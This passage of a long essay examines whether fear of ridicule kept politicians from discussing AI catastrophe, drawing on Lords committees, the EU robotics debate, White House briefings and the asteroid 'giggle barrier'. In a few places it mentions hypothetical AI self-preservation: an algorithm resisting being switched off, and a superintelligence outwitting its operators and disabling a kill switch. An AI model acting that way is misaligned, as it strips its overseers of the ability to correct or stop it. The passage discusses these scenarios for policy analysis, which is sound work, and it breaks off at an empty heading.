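A House of Lords inquiry in 2020 and 2021 seems much better suited to AI catastrophe. The government's handling of Covid-19 had shown how badly a country can prepare for a disaster that experts expect, and the Lords set up a committee to consider "risk assessment and risk planning in the context of disruptive national hazards". Its members included Clement-Jones; Martin Rees, who had co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; and Des Browne, a former defence secretary and a visiting researcher at the centre. According to CSIC's *government responds select committee report considering risk assessment and risk planning*, the committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses. *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee* explained how to define and classify extreme risks, including global catastrophic and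 existential ones.

In *Three lines of defence*, Toby Ord gave the peers a rough personal estimate of about 1 in 10 for the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, over the next hundred years. His estimates were 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He warned that other experts would differ. He also proposed eight new units in government departments. The AI unit, in the business department, would have three civil servants and cost £260,000 a year.

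Ord presented the risk he rated highest modestly. His one-page summary lists pandemics first, then extreme climate change and nuclear conflict, and unaligned AI last. Yet by his own figures, AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics and a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. His proposed biosecurity unit would have six staff and cost £514,000, about twice as much as the AI unit. He may have led with what the peers would find easiest to accept in the middle of a pandemic. He may also have thought that a government could do more about viruses. He did not hide AI, since he put its unit first in his list of eight.

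The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) records a session on 13 January 2021 about the risks of technology in general, including AI. Simon Beard of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk began by saying that he was going to sound "a bit like a doom-monger", but that the committee had invited an existential risk expert. He then talked about food supplies and climate change, not AI. He studied catastrophe for a living and the peers had asked to hear about it, but he still thought it wise to joke first about how he would sound.

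Stephen Cave, who ran a Cambridge centre on the future of AI, told the peers that for most of his life AI had been "an entirely fictional construct". He thought modern AI was much closer to what people used to call big data than to *The Terminator*. But he argued that AI could make many different disasters more likely, which is a different concern from a single machine escaping control. He asked the peers to imagine a committee considering the risks of the steam engine two hundred years earlier. It might have worried about exploding boilers and missed the industrialisation of war.

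The journalist John Thornhill of the *Financial Times* said experts were widely divided on existential risk from AI, with Stuart Russell at one end and the roboticist Rodney Brooks at the other. He had also suggested that science-fiction writers might be better than policy analysts at imagining how different risks could combine. The peers on the committee showed little fear of being associated with science fiction. Their chairman, James Arbuthnot, replied that they were going to question some of these writers and asked Thornhill to send in questions for them.

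They still spent little of the session on loss of control. Rees could have raised it with more authority than anyone else on the committee, but his question on AI was whether it would make cyberattacks worse. He had been writing about existential risk for almost two decades, so he can hardly have been shy of the subject. He may have found cyberattacks more pressing, or the members may have divided up their questions beforehand.

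The witnesses gave a more procedural reason for the government's neglect of AI catastrophe. Beard told the peers that the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified exercise that guides much of Britain's planning, considered risks only in the immediate future and treated them as separate events. In an annex to Ord's paper, the researchers Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon add that the assessment left out low-probability and emerging risks. Officials who followed these rules would have excluded superintelligence even if they took it seriously.

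The same method also failed with a danger that did not invite ridicule. According to the annex, the public version of the assessment estimated that emerging infectious diseases, the category that would include Covid-19, could cause up to 100 deaths. Ridicule therefore cannot be the only reason such documents omitted or understated dangers.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. The Science Media Centre describes the report as an assessment of how the government plans for "severe and existential risks", and gives pandemics, biological threats, climate change and space weather as examples, but not AI. Few voters think about space weather, meaning solar storms that can damage satellites and power grids, so a danger did not have to be well known to be listed. But solar storms have caused blackouts, and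 in 2021 no AI system had yet caused a comparable disaster. AI's absence could therefore reflect its lack of a track record as easily as a wish to avoid sounding like science fiction. A list of examples also gives only a rough idea of what a report covers.

### A British strategy that raised AGI unprompted

The British government had taken a clearer position three months earlier. Its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, published more than a year before ChatGPT was released, said the government took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. It also promised to work with defence and national security officials and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. The strategy was mostly about investment, skills and economic growth, and could have left out AGI entirely.

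They did include a distancing statement, conceding that AGI might seem like a science-fiction idea but adding that concern about it was by no means confined to the fringes of the field. They probably expected some readers to laugh, and handled this as Stringer had, who apologised and asked anyway.

The strategy is evidence against the strongest form of the claim about fear of ridicule. Civil servants wrote the sentence, ministers approved it, and the government published it at a time when the subject was supposedly too embarrassing to raise. A weaker form of the claim could still be true. The passage is a small part of a long document, and a minister risks much less ridicule from a sentence that few journalists will read than from a speech. The promise was also easy to make because it did not require the government to regulate anyone.

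By February 2024 the British government had hosted the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the prime minister had spoken publicly about extinction. That month the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI*, which treated catastrophic and existential risks separately. The committee thought a catastrophe that killed thousands of people in Britain was unlikely within three years but could not be ruled out. It thought existential risks would almost certainly not materialise within three years and were highly likely not to within ten.

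The peers advised the government to keep watching for such dangers, but not to let them distract it from the benefits of AI and from more immediate harms. The White House had published much the same advice in 2016, as had the Lords in 2018. This time, however, the peers defined the dangers, estimated how likely they were and gave dates that others could check. Their forecasts could turn out to be wrong, but making them suggests that the peers were not trying to avoid the subject.

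### Embarrassment, judgement or remit

The 2024 report appeared after the subject had become respectable. If embarrassment had been the main reason earlier reports treated it briefly, officials should have expressed more alarm by then. The peers wrote at greater length but still thought the worst outcomes remote. They were mostly different people from those who had written in 2018, and some may have been reacting against the attention that extinction had received in 2023. Still, the report suggests that the earlier committees' doubts were real, and that they would have had them even if the subject had been respectable.

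The evidence best supports the view that the White House report and both Lords reports on AI reflected a considered judgement that the risk was remote. Each report gave reasons, and the chairman repeated them in public in 2018. Remit matters more in explaining the Commons report, whose call for evidence was mainly about the economy and research, and the national risk assessment, whose rules excluded all emerging dangers. The record doesn't show whether judgement or embarrassment shaped the Parliament's resolution, although it kept its reference to Frankenstein, which is some evidence against embarrassment.

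The evidence of embarrassment comes mostly from how people introduced the subject. Stringer apologised for raising it, and the British strategy conceded that AGI might seem like fiction, but both raised it anyway. Beard's joke about doom-mongers introduced remarks on food and climate change, so it is evidence of unease about catastrophe in general, not about AI. Anyone who dropped the subject out of embarrassment would have left no trace in a transcript or published report, so these texts are bound to understate how often embarrassment kept people quiet.

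Judgement is also hard to separate from dismissal by association. In 2018, the peers judged superintelligence remote after witnesses told them that Hollywood had exaggerated it. They could have reached that view from the state of the technology alone, since many AI researchers held it. But a committee that already regards a danger as a misunderstanding people pick up from films is less likely to call witnesses who would argue otherwise, and its report will then accurately record that the evidence it heard did not support the concern.

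## How were politicians treated when they raised the danger?

When Graham Stringer asked about Skynet at a Commons hearing in 2016, his colleagues teased him for the rest of the session. The teasing was mild, and hardly anyone outside the room noticed. An official deciding whether to mention loss of control in a speech would have worried more about newspapers, political rivals and her chances of promotion. Only a handful of documented cases show how she might have been treated, and in several of them people were laughing at something other than the danger.

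### The Luddite Award

In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster adoption of technology, announced ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, a satirical prize for opponents of innovation. The nominees included "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking (ITIF 2015). A month later, the "alarmists" won with 27% of a public vote (ITIF 2016).

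The winners were scientists and technologists, but several of the other nominees were in government. ITIF nominated California's governor for vetoing radio chips in driving licences, a number of states for limiting automatic number-plate readers, and the Federal Communications Commission. A congressional aide who read the list would have seen that ITIF was willing to mock officials, and that voters had ranked warnings about AI above everything the officials had done.

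However, ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" were unhelpful because they spooked policymakers and the public, which could reduce support for research. He feared that officials would believe Musk's warnings, not that they would laugh at them. He may have exaggerated this fear to justify the prize, but as the head of a Washington think tank, he presumably had some idea of what made officials nervous.

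No official is known to have changed course because of the award. Four months later, Nicola Blackwood opened the Commons hearing by quoting Musk on "summoning the demon", the remark Atkinson had called inflammatory. *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, an article in the computing society publication ACM Ubiquity, called the award "dumb when it started" and no better since.

### A pulp novel in the European Parliament

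Mady Delvaux, who drafted the European Parliament's resolution on robots, gave one of the plainest warnings by an elected politician before ChatGPT. Without rules, she told the news site EurActiv, "humanity could face the apocalyptic scenario where robots turn on their human masters". Agence France-Presse (AFP) repeated the remark in a January 2017 report, which The Journal published as *Robots should be given legal status as 'electronic persons'*. AFP did not mock her, and most of its report covered driverless cars, insurance and kill switches.

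Euronews (2017) was just as sober, and mentioned the question of whether AI might overtake human intelligence within decades. The International Business Times joked about machines that "go all Terminator on us" and treated the worst outcome as science fiction. But it also fairly summarized Nick Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent machine could outwit its operators and disable a kill switch.

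Delvaux met more hostility from other politicians when the full Parliament debated her report on 15 February. According to the transcript, the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki (debata)* (2017), she began by saying that robots and AI were not science fiction. Arne Gericke, a German member of a conservative group, later compared her report to a cheap pulp novel and said the only difference was that the report had been written to become law. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, warned that people who think of robots in terms of *Star Wars* and *Terminator* "get it wrong".

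These attacks were mostly about something other than the danger, though they look like what a worried official would dread. Gericke objected to rules of behaviour that Delvaux had taken from science fiction, and above all to her suggestion that the most advanced robots might one day have the legal status of "electronic persons". Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, called the same suggestion "pure science fiction". Gilles Lebreton, of the French far right, told the chamber that robots would soon be more intelligent than humans, and Laura Ferrara, an Italian member, raised the same possibility. Nobody used the Parliament's procedure for challenging a speaker against either of them.

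Evelyn Regner, an Austrian socialist, challenged Gericke by asking whether he had actually read the report, and he conceded that he did not reject all of it. Other members praised Delvaux's report. Virginie Rozière called it courageous, and Dario Tamburrano called it the most lucid and far-sighted text he had read.

Critics kept likening the idea of electronic persons to science fiction. The legal news service Out-Law reported that a study for the Parliament's own legal affairs committee said the idea's supporters had "a fanciful vision of the robot". In April 2018, 162 experts complained to the European Commission that the idea showed a view of robots "deformed by science fiction", according to Hansens in *Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. Delvaux replied that they had read only part of her report. She said the Parliament had only asked the Commission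 to study the idea, and that she would rather hold liable whoever was best placed to prevent the harm.

The Commission has never proposed such a legal status. If ridicule defeated any idea about AI in Europe, it was probably this one, but its opponents also had a serious objection. Lebreton and Gericke both argued that manufacturers could escape liability if the law treated a robot as a person. That objection would have hurt the proposal even if it had not sounded like science fiction.

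Delvaux did not complain of ridicule when she discussed the report in a 2018 interview with Laurent Standaert of the Green European Journal. She recalled that industry had "screamed" about the idea of taxing robots. When he asked about the coming European elections, she said that parties were not discussing deep changes to society because "people don't want to scare voters". This differs from a fear of ridicule because it assumes that voters would believe what politicians told them.

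### Boris Johnson's terminators

Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, spoke to the United Nations General Assembly late at night on 24 September 2019. In *PM speech to the UN General Assembly* (Johnson, 2019), he said that British prime ministers usually came to pledge support for the rules of a peaceful world, but that nobody could ignore technology, "a gathering force" reshaping the future. He went on to mention "terrifying limbless chickens", a fridge that beeps for more cheese, and "pink-eyed terminators" sent back from the future to cull the human race.

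Boris Johnson's UN speech about technology amused reporters. Tangermann, in *5 Insane Quotes From Boris Johnson's Bizarre UN Speech About Tech*, suggested that Johnson had watched too much of the television series *Black Mirror* or had fired his speechwriter. Gizmodo compared his delivery to a third grader reading a book report and said the delegates looked both amused and concerned. The Associated Press called the speech "astonishing" in Egypt Independent's *Johnson: 'Terrifying limbless chickens' but little Brexit*.

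Johnson was warning about some things and joking about others. The Journal's *Amidst crisis at home, Johnson talks 'limbless chickens' and 'pink-eyed terminators'* (2019) shows that his main worry was governments and companies using technology to watch and control people. AFP, in Dawn's *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019), described his tone as light but his subject as serious. The terminators were almost certainly a joke. He said they came from the future, and time travel is the one part of the film that even people who take Skynet seriously leave out. Someone warning about loss of control would have described a machine that resists correction. Johnson also ended by expressing optimism about technology.

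He is therefore a poor example of a politician punished for a warning about AI catastrophe. He was trying to be funny, and some of the delegates laughed. Journalists had another reason to find the speech strange. Hours earlier, the UK Supreme Court had ruled his suspension of Parliament unlawful, and he mentioned Brexit only in a quip.

The speech could still have discouraged others. A civil servant who wanted to brief ministers on AGI that autumn would have known that the prime minister had just joked about it. But it can't have discouraged them for long, because two years later Johnson's government published the *National AI Strategy*, which promised to take the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously.

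### The headline the press wanted

Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, has described a different problem with the press. He sat on the House of Lords committee that reported on AI in 2018. In a later Lords debate on autonomous weapons (*Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*), he recalled that the committee had offered the media many lines, and the one they wanted was something like "Killer robots will destroy humanity, says Lords committee".

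The committee had written that the real risks were far more mundane, so this headline would have attributed to its members a view they had rejected. A journalist who wants such a headline expects it to alarm or entertain readers, and isn't necessarily mocking the peers. Such headlines still give a committee a good reason to be brief about extinction, because one vivid paragraph could push the rest of a long report out of the news, including the recommendations its members cared about most. Even members who felt no embarrassment might cut the paragraph to avoid that.

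Holmes did not say that his committee cut anything. He gave the wording from memory about six years later and did not name a newspaper. He also did not seem resentful, since he added that the subject had been "incredibly important" then and still was.

### Laughter at the White House

The best-known laughter about AI catastrophe occurred in the White House briefing room on 30 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter, signed by more than a thousand people, calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records the whole exchange. Peter Doocy, a Fox News reporter, asked whether the government would regulate AI as the signatories wanted. Jean-Pierre answered seriously and referred to AI principles the administration had published in October 2022.

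Doocy then quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had written that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". "Would you agree that does not sound good?" Doocy asked. Reporters laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who told him his delivery was "quite something". Doocy said the prediction sounded crazy and asked whether it was. She replied that the government had a comprehensive process in place, and a moment later said it was taking the matter "very seriously".

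Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* treated the exchange as comedy and wrote of a "looming robot apocalypse". Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reported it seriously. Asher (2023), in The Independent's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, began with the laughter and then explained the open letter's case in the letter's own terms. Three weeks later, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) wrote in New Scientist's *Facing AI extinction* that Jean-Pierre had been unable to suppress her laughter at the question of whether the worry was crazy, and that "unfortunately, the answer is no".

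Doocy, who was not a politician, raised the danger that day by putting a writer's words to Jean-Pierre in a question phrased as a joke. She had answered his plain question about the letter without a smile, but she laughed at his understatement about everyone dying and commented on how he had delivered it. Even so, any official who watched the clip would have seen a spokeswoman for the president laugh at a warning of extinction, and might not have thought much about how the question was phrased.

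Two months later, on 31 May, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, a reporter asked John Kirby, a spokesman for the National Security Council, whether the council took the warning seriously. Kirby said that AI held both promise and peril, and that "we're taking this extremely seriously" (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). In *AI #14*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) was delighted that "no one laughed" this time when the question was asked at the White House.

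The transcript supports him. It marks no laughter after the question about extinction, although the White House stenographers noted some a few minutes later, after a joke about the debt limit. But it is hard to say why nobody laughed at the question. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed the new statement, whereas Yudkowsky had written his alarming article alone. The second reporter also asked a plain question with no punchline, and asked it of a retired admiral who had spent most of the previous 40 minutes discussing the war in Ukraine.

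Jean-Pierre answered by pointing to a process and a blueprint, and Kirby answered by pointing to a meeting with technology executives. Neither said whether extinction was possible.

### Did mockery of the fear become the greater risk?

By the end of 2023, at least one critic thought the danger to careers had reversed. Andrew Orlowski argued in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023) that British politicians had spent the year living in a piece of science fiction. The article appeared in Spiked, a British online magazine hostile to much official thinking on risk. His main targets were the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and Sunak's adviser Matthew Clifford. In June, The Times had put Clifford's warning that there were two years to save the world on its front page. In the autumn, Sunak had said AGI could create existential threats on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war,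 and in November he had hosted the Bletchley Park summit.

Orlowski claimed that mocking such fears now damaged a career as badly as questioning whether climate change was an existential threat. His evidence came from an unnamed "Whitehall insider", who told him that people who doubted how much progress AI had really made could "kiss goodbye to a career in SW1", the postcode of Westminster.

One anonymous remark can't establish Orlowski's claim that people in government kept quiet about their doubts, just as Nate Soares's anonymous dinner companion can't establish that Congress was full of frightened members. Orlowski himself called speculation about killer AI "a bit like QAnon for posh people" and went on writing a weekly column for the Telegraph, but columnists are expected to provoke, and his claim was about people who work in government. The claim is fairly plausible for officials who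 depend on a prime minister, because once he adopts a view, they have a reason to hide their doubts, as Kuran's model would predict. A backbencher with no ties to Downing Street could still have feared the newspapers.

Orlowski was less reliable on the government's earlier views. He wrote that the *National AI Strategy* of 2021 gave existential risk three paragraphs at the end of a 62-page document and concluded, sensibly in his view, that AI was not very likely to harm anyone. Such brief coverage fits the view that officials were cautious about the subject, but the conclusion he described does not match the strategy's promise to take the risk seriously.

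Orlowski's article also contains the clearest case of a journalist mocking a legislator for raising loss of control. In March 2023 Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP on the Commons science committee, asked representatives of BT, Microsoft and Google how anyone would stop "a very clever, well-fuelled future-planning algorithm" that had an interest in surviving, short of pulling every server out of the wall. Her question is close to the one researchers ask about shutdown. Nine months later, when her own party's leader was saying similar things, Orlowski called her question "a very strange flight of fancy" and led with her speculation that such a machine might decide to kill every cow on the planet.

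Other politicians have since gone further than Fletcher, and the outlets that reported them did not make such jokes. In September 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited other senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported this without irony, and compared the AI companies' warnings to Boeing's head of safety telling an airline passenger that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Axios saw more political risk in public anger about jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

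### Asteroids and the "giggle barrier"

British politicians had a similar experience with asteroids, another danger that sounds like a film plot. Lembit Öpik, a Liberal Democrat MP and the grandson of a comet expert, took up the subject in the late 1990s. After his efforts and a four-year campaign by the group Spaceguard UK, the government announced a task force on near-Earth objects on 4 January 2000 (Spaceflight Now, *Task force to report on 'deep impact' asteroid threat*, 2000). Its three members delivered 14 recommendations that September.

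Lord Tanlaw, who opened a Lords debate on the task force's report in March 2001, believed that ridicule had held the subject back. According to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, he said a lack of political credibility had delayed serious debate on both sides of the Atlantic. He praised the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, for having the "political courage" to lift asteroids above the "giggle barrier", and credited Öpik with preparing the ground. Lord Razzall agreed that the subject deserved better than giggles, then joked that an asteroid called "a Sainsbury" would give the name a new meaning for shoppers.

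Tanlaw knew the subject well, but he was guessing about the cause of the delay. In the same speech he recalled trying to interest the Lords in greenhouse gases 25 years earlier, without suggesting that anyone had laughed at the subject. He complained that governments procrastinate for a long time over any such problem, especially if it costs money.

The laughter continued after the government had acted. In September 2003 Tanlaw asked about an asteroid that astronomers had just discovered. Sainsbury began to give the odds of a collision in 2058, which were about one in 8.3 million, but peers interrupted with "Hear, hear!" before he reached the number. Tanlaw observed that the "giggle" factor was still alive and well, and later said that his colleagues "have had their fun" (Hansard, 2003). Sainsbury told them the subject was more interesting than people thought. He said that, as far as he knew,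 the government had carried out all the recommendations, although in some cases it still had to find the money for telescopes.

That exception was important because the task force had wanted a new three-metre telescope, and its report was mostly about how to find dangerous objects. When Sainsbury first responded, in February 2001, he agreed with many of the recommendations but promised little immediate action, according to *British government responds to NEO task force report* (Foust 2001). The government did set up a public information centre, as BBC News reported in 2002. Öpik was then asking for about £80 million over ten years, or £1 million a year from each G8 country. In September 2003 he was still asking ministers what they had done about each recommendation (Hansard 2003).

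The government took the cheap measures while people were still laughing, but put off the expensive one, the telescope. Ridicule may have made the telescope easier to refuse. But treasuries also refuse to fund plenty of scientific instruments that nobody finds funny, and a danger with odds of millions to one is a weak reason to spend money.

Öpik seems to have gained from the subject at first. Lib Dem Voice's *We need a cosmic plan*, written when he was still an MP, describes asteroids as the subject that first brought him to public attention. In the parliamentary record, peers laugh at asteroids but speak of him with respect.

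Action on asteroids was also easier to argue for than action on superintelligence. Tanlaw could tell the Lords that about 1,500 near-Earth objects were at least a kilometre across and that a smaller one had exploded over Siberia in 1908, and then ask for a telescope. In 2016 a politician worried about superintelligence had nothing to count and no agreed equipment to request. If the giggling delayed action on asteroids by several years despite that evidence, similar giggling could have delayed action on AI for longer.

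### What it cost them

Nobody in these cases demonstrably lost office or influence for warning about AI catastrophe or asteroids.

| Politician | Who mocked them or their subject | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lembit Öpik, from the late 1990s | Peers, who laughed at asteroids | He kept his seat until 2010 |
| Mady Delvaux, 2017 | Fellow members, mainly over electronic persons | The Parliament adopted an amended version of her resolution the day after the debate |
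| Boris Johnson, 2019 | Several news outlets | He won a general election that December and stayed in office until 2022 |
| Katherine Fletcher, 2023 | Spiked | She lost her seat in 2024, when the Conservatives lost most of theirs |
| Rishi Sunak, 2023 | Spiked | He lost the 2024 election |

The Conservatives had trailed in the polls since before Sunak became prime minister, so his AI summit can hardly explain their defeat. Two politicians who warned about AI earlier also did well enough. Brad Sherman, who raised the subject in Congress in 2007, was still a member 18 years later. Andrew Leigh published his book on existential risk while in opposition and later became an assistant minister.

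Ridicule did not stop officials from acting in these cases either. The European Parliament passed its resolution a day after Gericke compared it to a pulp novel, Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI seven months after his press secretary laughed, and Sainsbury defended his asteroid policy over the noise of his own colleagues. But in each case someone with authority had already decided the subject was worth attention. Tanlaw was complaining about the years before that, when no minister had taken up asteroids and a backbencher who raised them had no powerful allies. Ridicule probably does the most harm at that stage, and records of it are scarcest then because there is no policy to report on.

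These cases are too few to show how risky it was to speak. They are mostly British or American, and people remember them because something funny or important happened. Johnson was already famous for clowning, Sainsbury and Tanlaw sat in an unelected chamber, and Sunak ran the government, so ridicule could do less harm to them than to an ambitious junior minister. Such a minister also had to decide based on the reaction she expected, which may have been worse than any of them got. If a prime minister passed over a backbencher for a job because of a speech about AI that seemed odd, no newspaper would have reported it, and the backbencher may never have learned the reason.

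## Was the silence due to fear of ridicule, or to disbelief and lack of time?

Most officials never mentioned AI catastrophe. They may have feared ridicule, but they may also have never heard the argument, heard it and disbelieved it, had no time for it, seen nothing they could do about it, or thought that AI was already doing harm that mattered more. We would expect an official's other actions to differ depending on which reason applied.

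| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Fear of ridicule | She knows the argument, worries in private and passes up chances to speak |
| Never heard it | She cannot describe the argument when someone asks, and a good briefing changes what she says |
| Disbelief | She discusses the danger freely and rejects it, and changes her mind when the technology or her experts' advice changes |
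| No time | She neglects other remote dangers just as much, including ones that nobody laughs at |
| Nothing to do | She starts to speak once somebody offers a measure that her department could adopt |
| Present harms first | She talks about AI often, but about discrimination, jobs or fraud |

### A president who brought up *The Matrix*

In 2016 Barack Obama guest-edited an issue of Wired and discussed AI at the White House with Joi Ito, the director of MIT's Media Lab. Wired put the conversation online on 12 October, according to MIT News, the same day the White House published its report on AI.

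Obama himself described the frightening science-fiction scenario, in which computers become smarter than people, decide that "we're not all that useful", and either drug us or put us in the Matrix, the simulated world of the 1999 film. The Washington Examiner's *Obama geeks out over artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying, based on talks with his top science advisers, that "we're still a reasonably long way away from that". He thought general AI was worth thinking about, but mainly because it raised questions of choice and free will that also applied to specialised systems.

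Obama added that most people were worrying about their jobs, not about the singularity, the idea that machines might improve so fast that humans could no longer understand or control them. According to Jezebel's *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life*, he also advised keeping "somebody close to the power cord".

Obama made the comparison with films himself, which he probably would not have done if he had feared it. The press was also gentle with him. Crosbie, in *Obama Reassures USA*, found it "both reassuring and a little worrying" that a takeover like Skynet's was on the president's radar, and Jezebel congratulated Obama's science advisers.

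But Obama mentioned the danger to call it distant. A president can safely say that about a film plot, but would be ridiculed for saying the plot might come true. He was also about to leave office. The interview shows that a senior politician could talk about general AI in 2016, and it suggests that Obama didn't believe the danger was close. It doesn't show what would have happened to him if he had believed it was close and said so.

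The later writing of one of Obama's advisers makes the disbelief more convincing. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, had been one of his deputy chief technology officers. In January 2018, a year after Obama left office, Felten began a series of articles against the singularity, which Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018) recommended. Felten no longer had a government post to protect and could have voiced any worry about superintelligence he had kept quiet for the president's sake, but he argued the opposite.

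Felten's objection was about growth rates. If machine intelligence doubled in one year, then in six months, then in three, and so on, it would double infinitely many times within two years, which is what a singularity in the mathematical sense requires. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Felten wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting this. In a second post, for Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, he pointed out that ordinary exponential growth need not produce an explosion. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially, but it takes about 70 years to double.

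This argument doesn't address much of the danger, because officials could lose control of an AI system without any growth rate becoming infinite. But it is still a reason for doubt that has nothing to do with films. Thorstad (2024) made a fuller case of the same kind in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that philosophers who expect self-improving machines to quickly surpass humans rely on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Obama's advisers could also point to past predictions. Jezebel noted that their report cited a review of 95 forecasts, which found that people had been predicting general AI within 10 or 20 years ever since 1950.

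Officials who don't believe in a danger have no reason to keep quiet about it, and several in Donald Trump's second administration spoke out against fears about AI. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". That August, the White House adviser David Sacks argued against the fears in a long post on X, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*. A new frontier model later led officials to reconsider, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. People who were hiding a worry would not have gone to such trouble to attack it, and a change of mind after a new model also fits real disbelief. Trump himself was still largely brushing off concerns in September 2026, according to the headline of WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks*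 (2026).

By 2025, however, the subject was so prominent that officials had to take some position on it. In 2016 they could ignore it, and few of them had an expert like Felten among their colleagues to ask.

### Officials who had never had the conversation

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, and has spent two years meeting policymakers in Europe and at international organisations. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie (2026) estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He thinks this is the main reason they are not worried. By his rough count, at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums did not know that serious people consider it a big problem.

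A reader of Segerie's post proposed a ladder with eight rungs, from an official who has never heard of the risk to one who recruits other politicians. Self-censorship can keep an official on a middle rung, "privately concerned", instead of moving up to the next, "publicly concerned". Most of the people Segerie describes are on lower rungs and have no concern to hide.

If he is right about 2026, after three years of headlines about extinction, ignorance must have been even more common before ChatGPT. ControlAI also found that few British parliamentarians knew the subject before it briefed them. The US senator Ted Cruz may not have heard the argument about loss of control either. In a statement on AI regulation, he said that his colleagues had raised misinformation, discrimination and security with him, and that he had "a hard time viewing them as existential risks". Hardly anyone claims that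 misinformation will wipe out humanity, so Cruz was rejecting a weaker argument than the one about loss of control.

Segerie warns readers that he has a stake, since his think tank exists to hold these conversations. His figures are impressions from his own meetings. Some of the policymakers must have read about the danger in newspapers without discussing it with an expert.

He also offers a count of words in the 1,534 written submissions that organisations sent to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. "Cyber" appears in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A commenter objected that many submissions discussed the danger in other words. The commenter had an AI model read them all and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie reread the texts and replied that only about nine discussed extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable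 superintelligence. By either count, an official who read a handful of submissions at random would probably have found nothing on the subject.

Part of his argument undermines the rest. To show that campaigners must repeat themselves, he cites research by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median to about the 53rd percentile. He infers that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff achieves almost nothing. But if one conversation achieves so little, the lack of one cannot explain why most policymakers are calm. He would presumably answer that they lack a series of conversations. It may also be easier to inform someone who has no opinion than to change the mind of a voter who has one.

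### Discrediting, but not because of films

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, came to nearly the opposite conclusion at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. In Hyperdimensional's *The Moving and the Still*, he writes that AI policymakers around the world mostly know that some Americans expect superintelligence soon, but choose to deny that it matters. He says that talking about very powerful AI is not considered polite, and that in many circles it is "a little discrediting".

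This is a reputational risk, but Ball does not trace it to films. He gives two reasons for the denial. If the forecasts are right, many countries' plans for the future are worthless, which is painful to admit. And elites in much of the world hear "AGI" as an imperialist construct, a story that American technology companies tell to keep everyone else dependent on them. A diplomat from a developing country who warned about AGI in Delhi might have feared sounding like a spokesman for Silicon Valley, even if nobody there thought of science fiction.

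Two other accounts of the summit confirm that the subject was out of favour. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes a continued official shift away from frontier AI, even as company executives talked about AGI arriving soon. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) says that the agenda moved from safety towards adoption and development. Neither establishes the motive Ball describes. A government with no frontier laboratory has good practical reasons to ask how its hospitals and farms can use AI.

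The people with the most authority on the danger said little about it there. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had five minutes to address more than 20 heads of state. According to Segerie, he spent four minutes and 40 seconds on his company's new office in Bengaluru and its partnerships with the Indian firm Infosys, and 13 seconds on risks.

Ball and Segerie can both be right, because officials can know that some Americans fear superintelligence without ever having heard the reasons. Such officials dismiss the fear by association, but with American companies instead of Hollywood. Segerie mentions Ball's objection and replies that if officials distrust the messenger, the remedy is advocates independent of American laboratories. But Ball dates the change to 2024, so the taboo he describes cannot explain why officials were quiet in 2016, when few officials outside the United States saw AGI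 as an American project.

Boing Boing also made an unflattering comparison to religion when it recommended Felten's articles. It called the singularity a spiritual belief system and repeated an old joke name for it, "the Rapture of the Nerds".

### Busy officials and present harms

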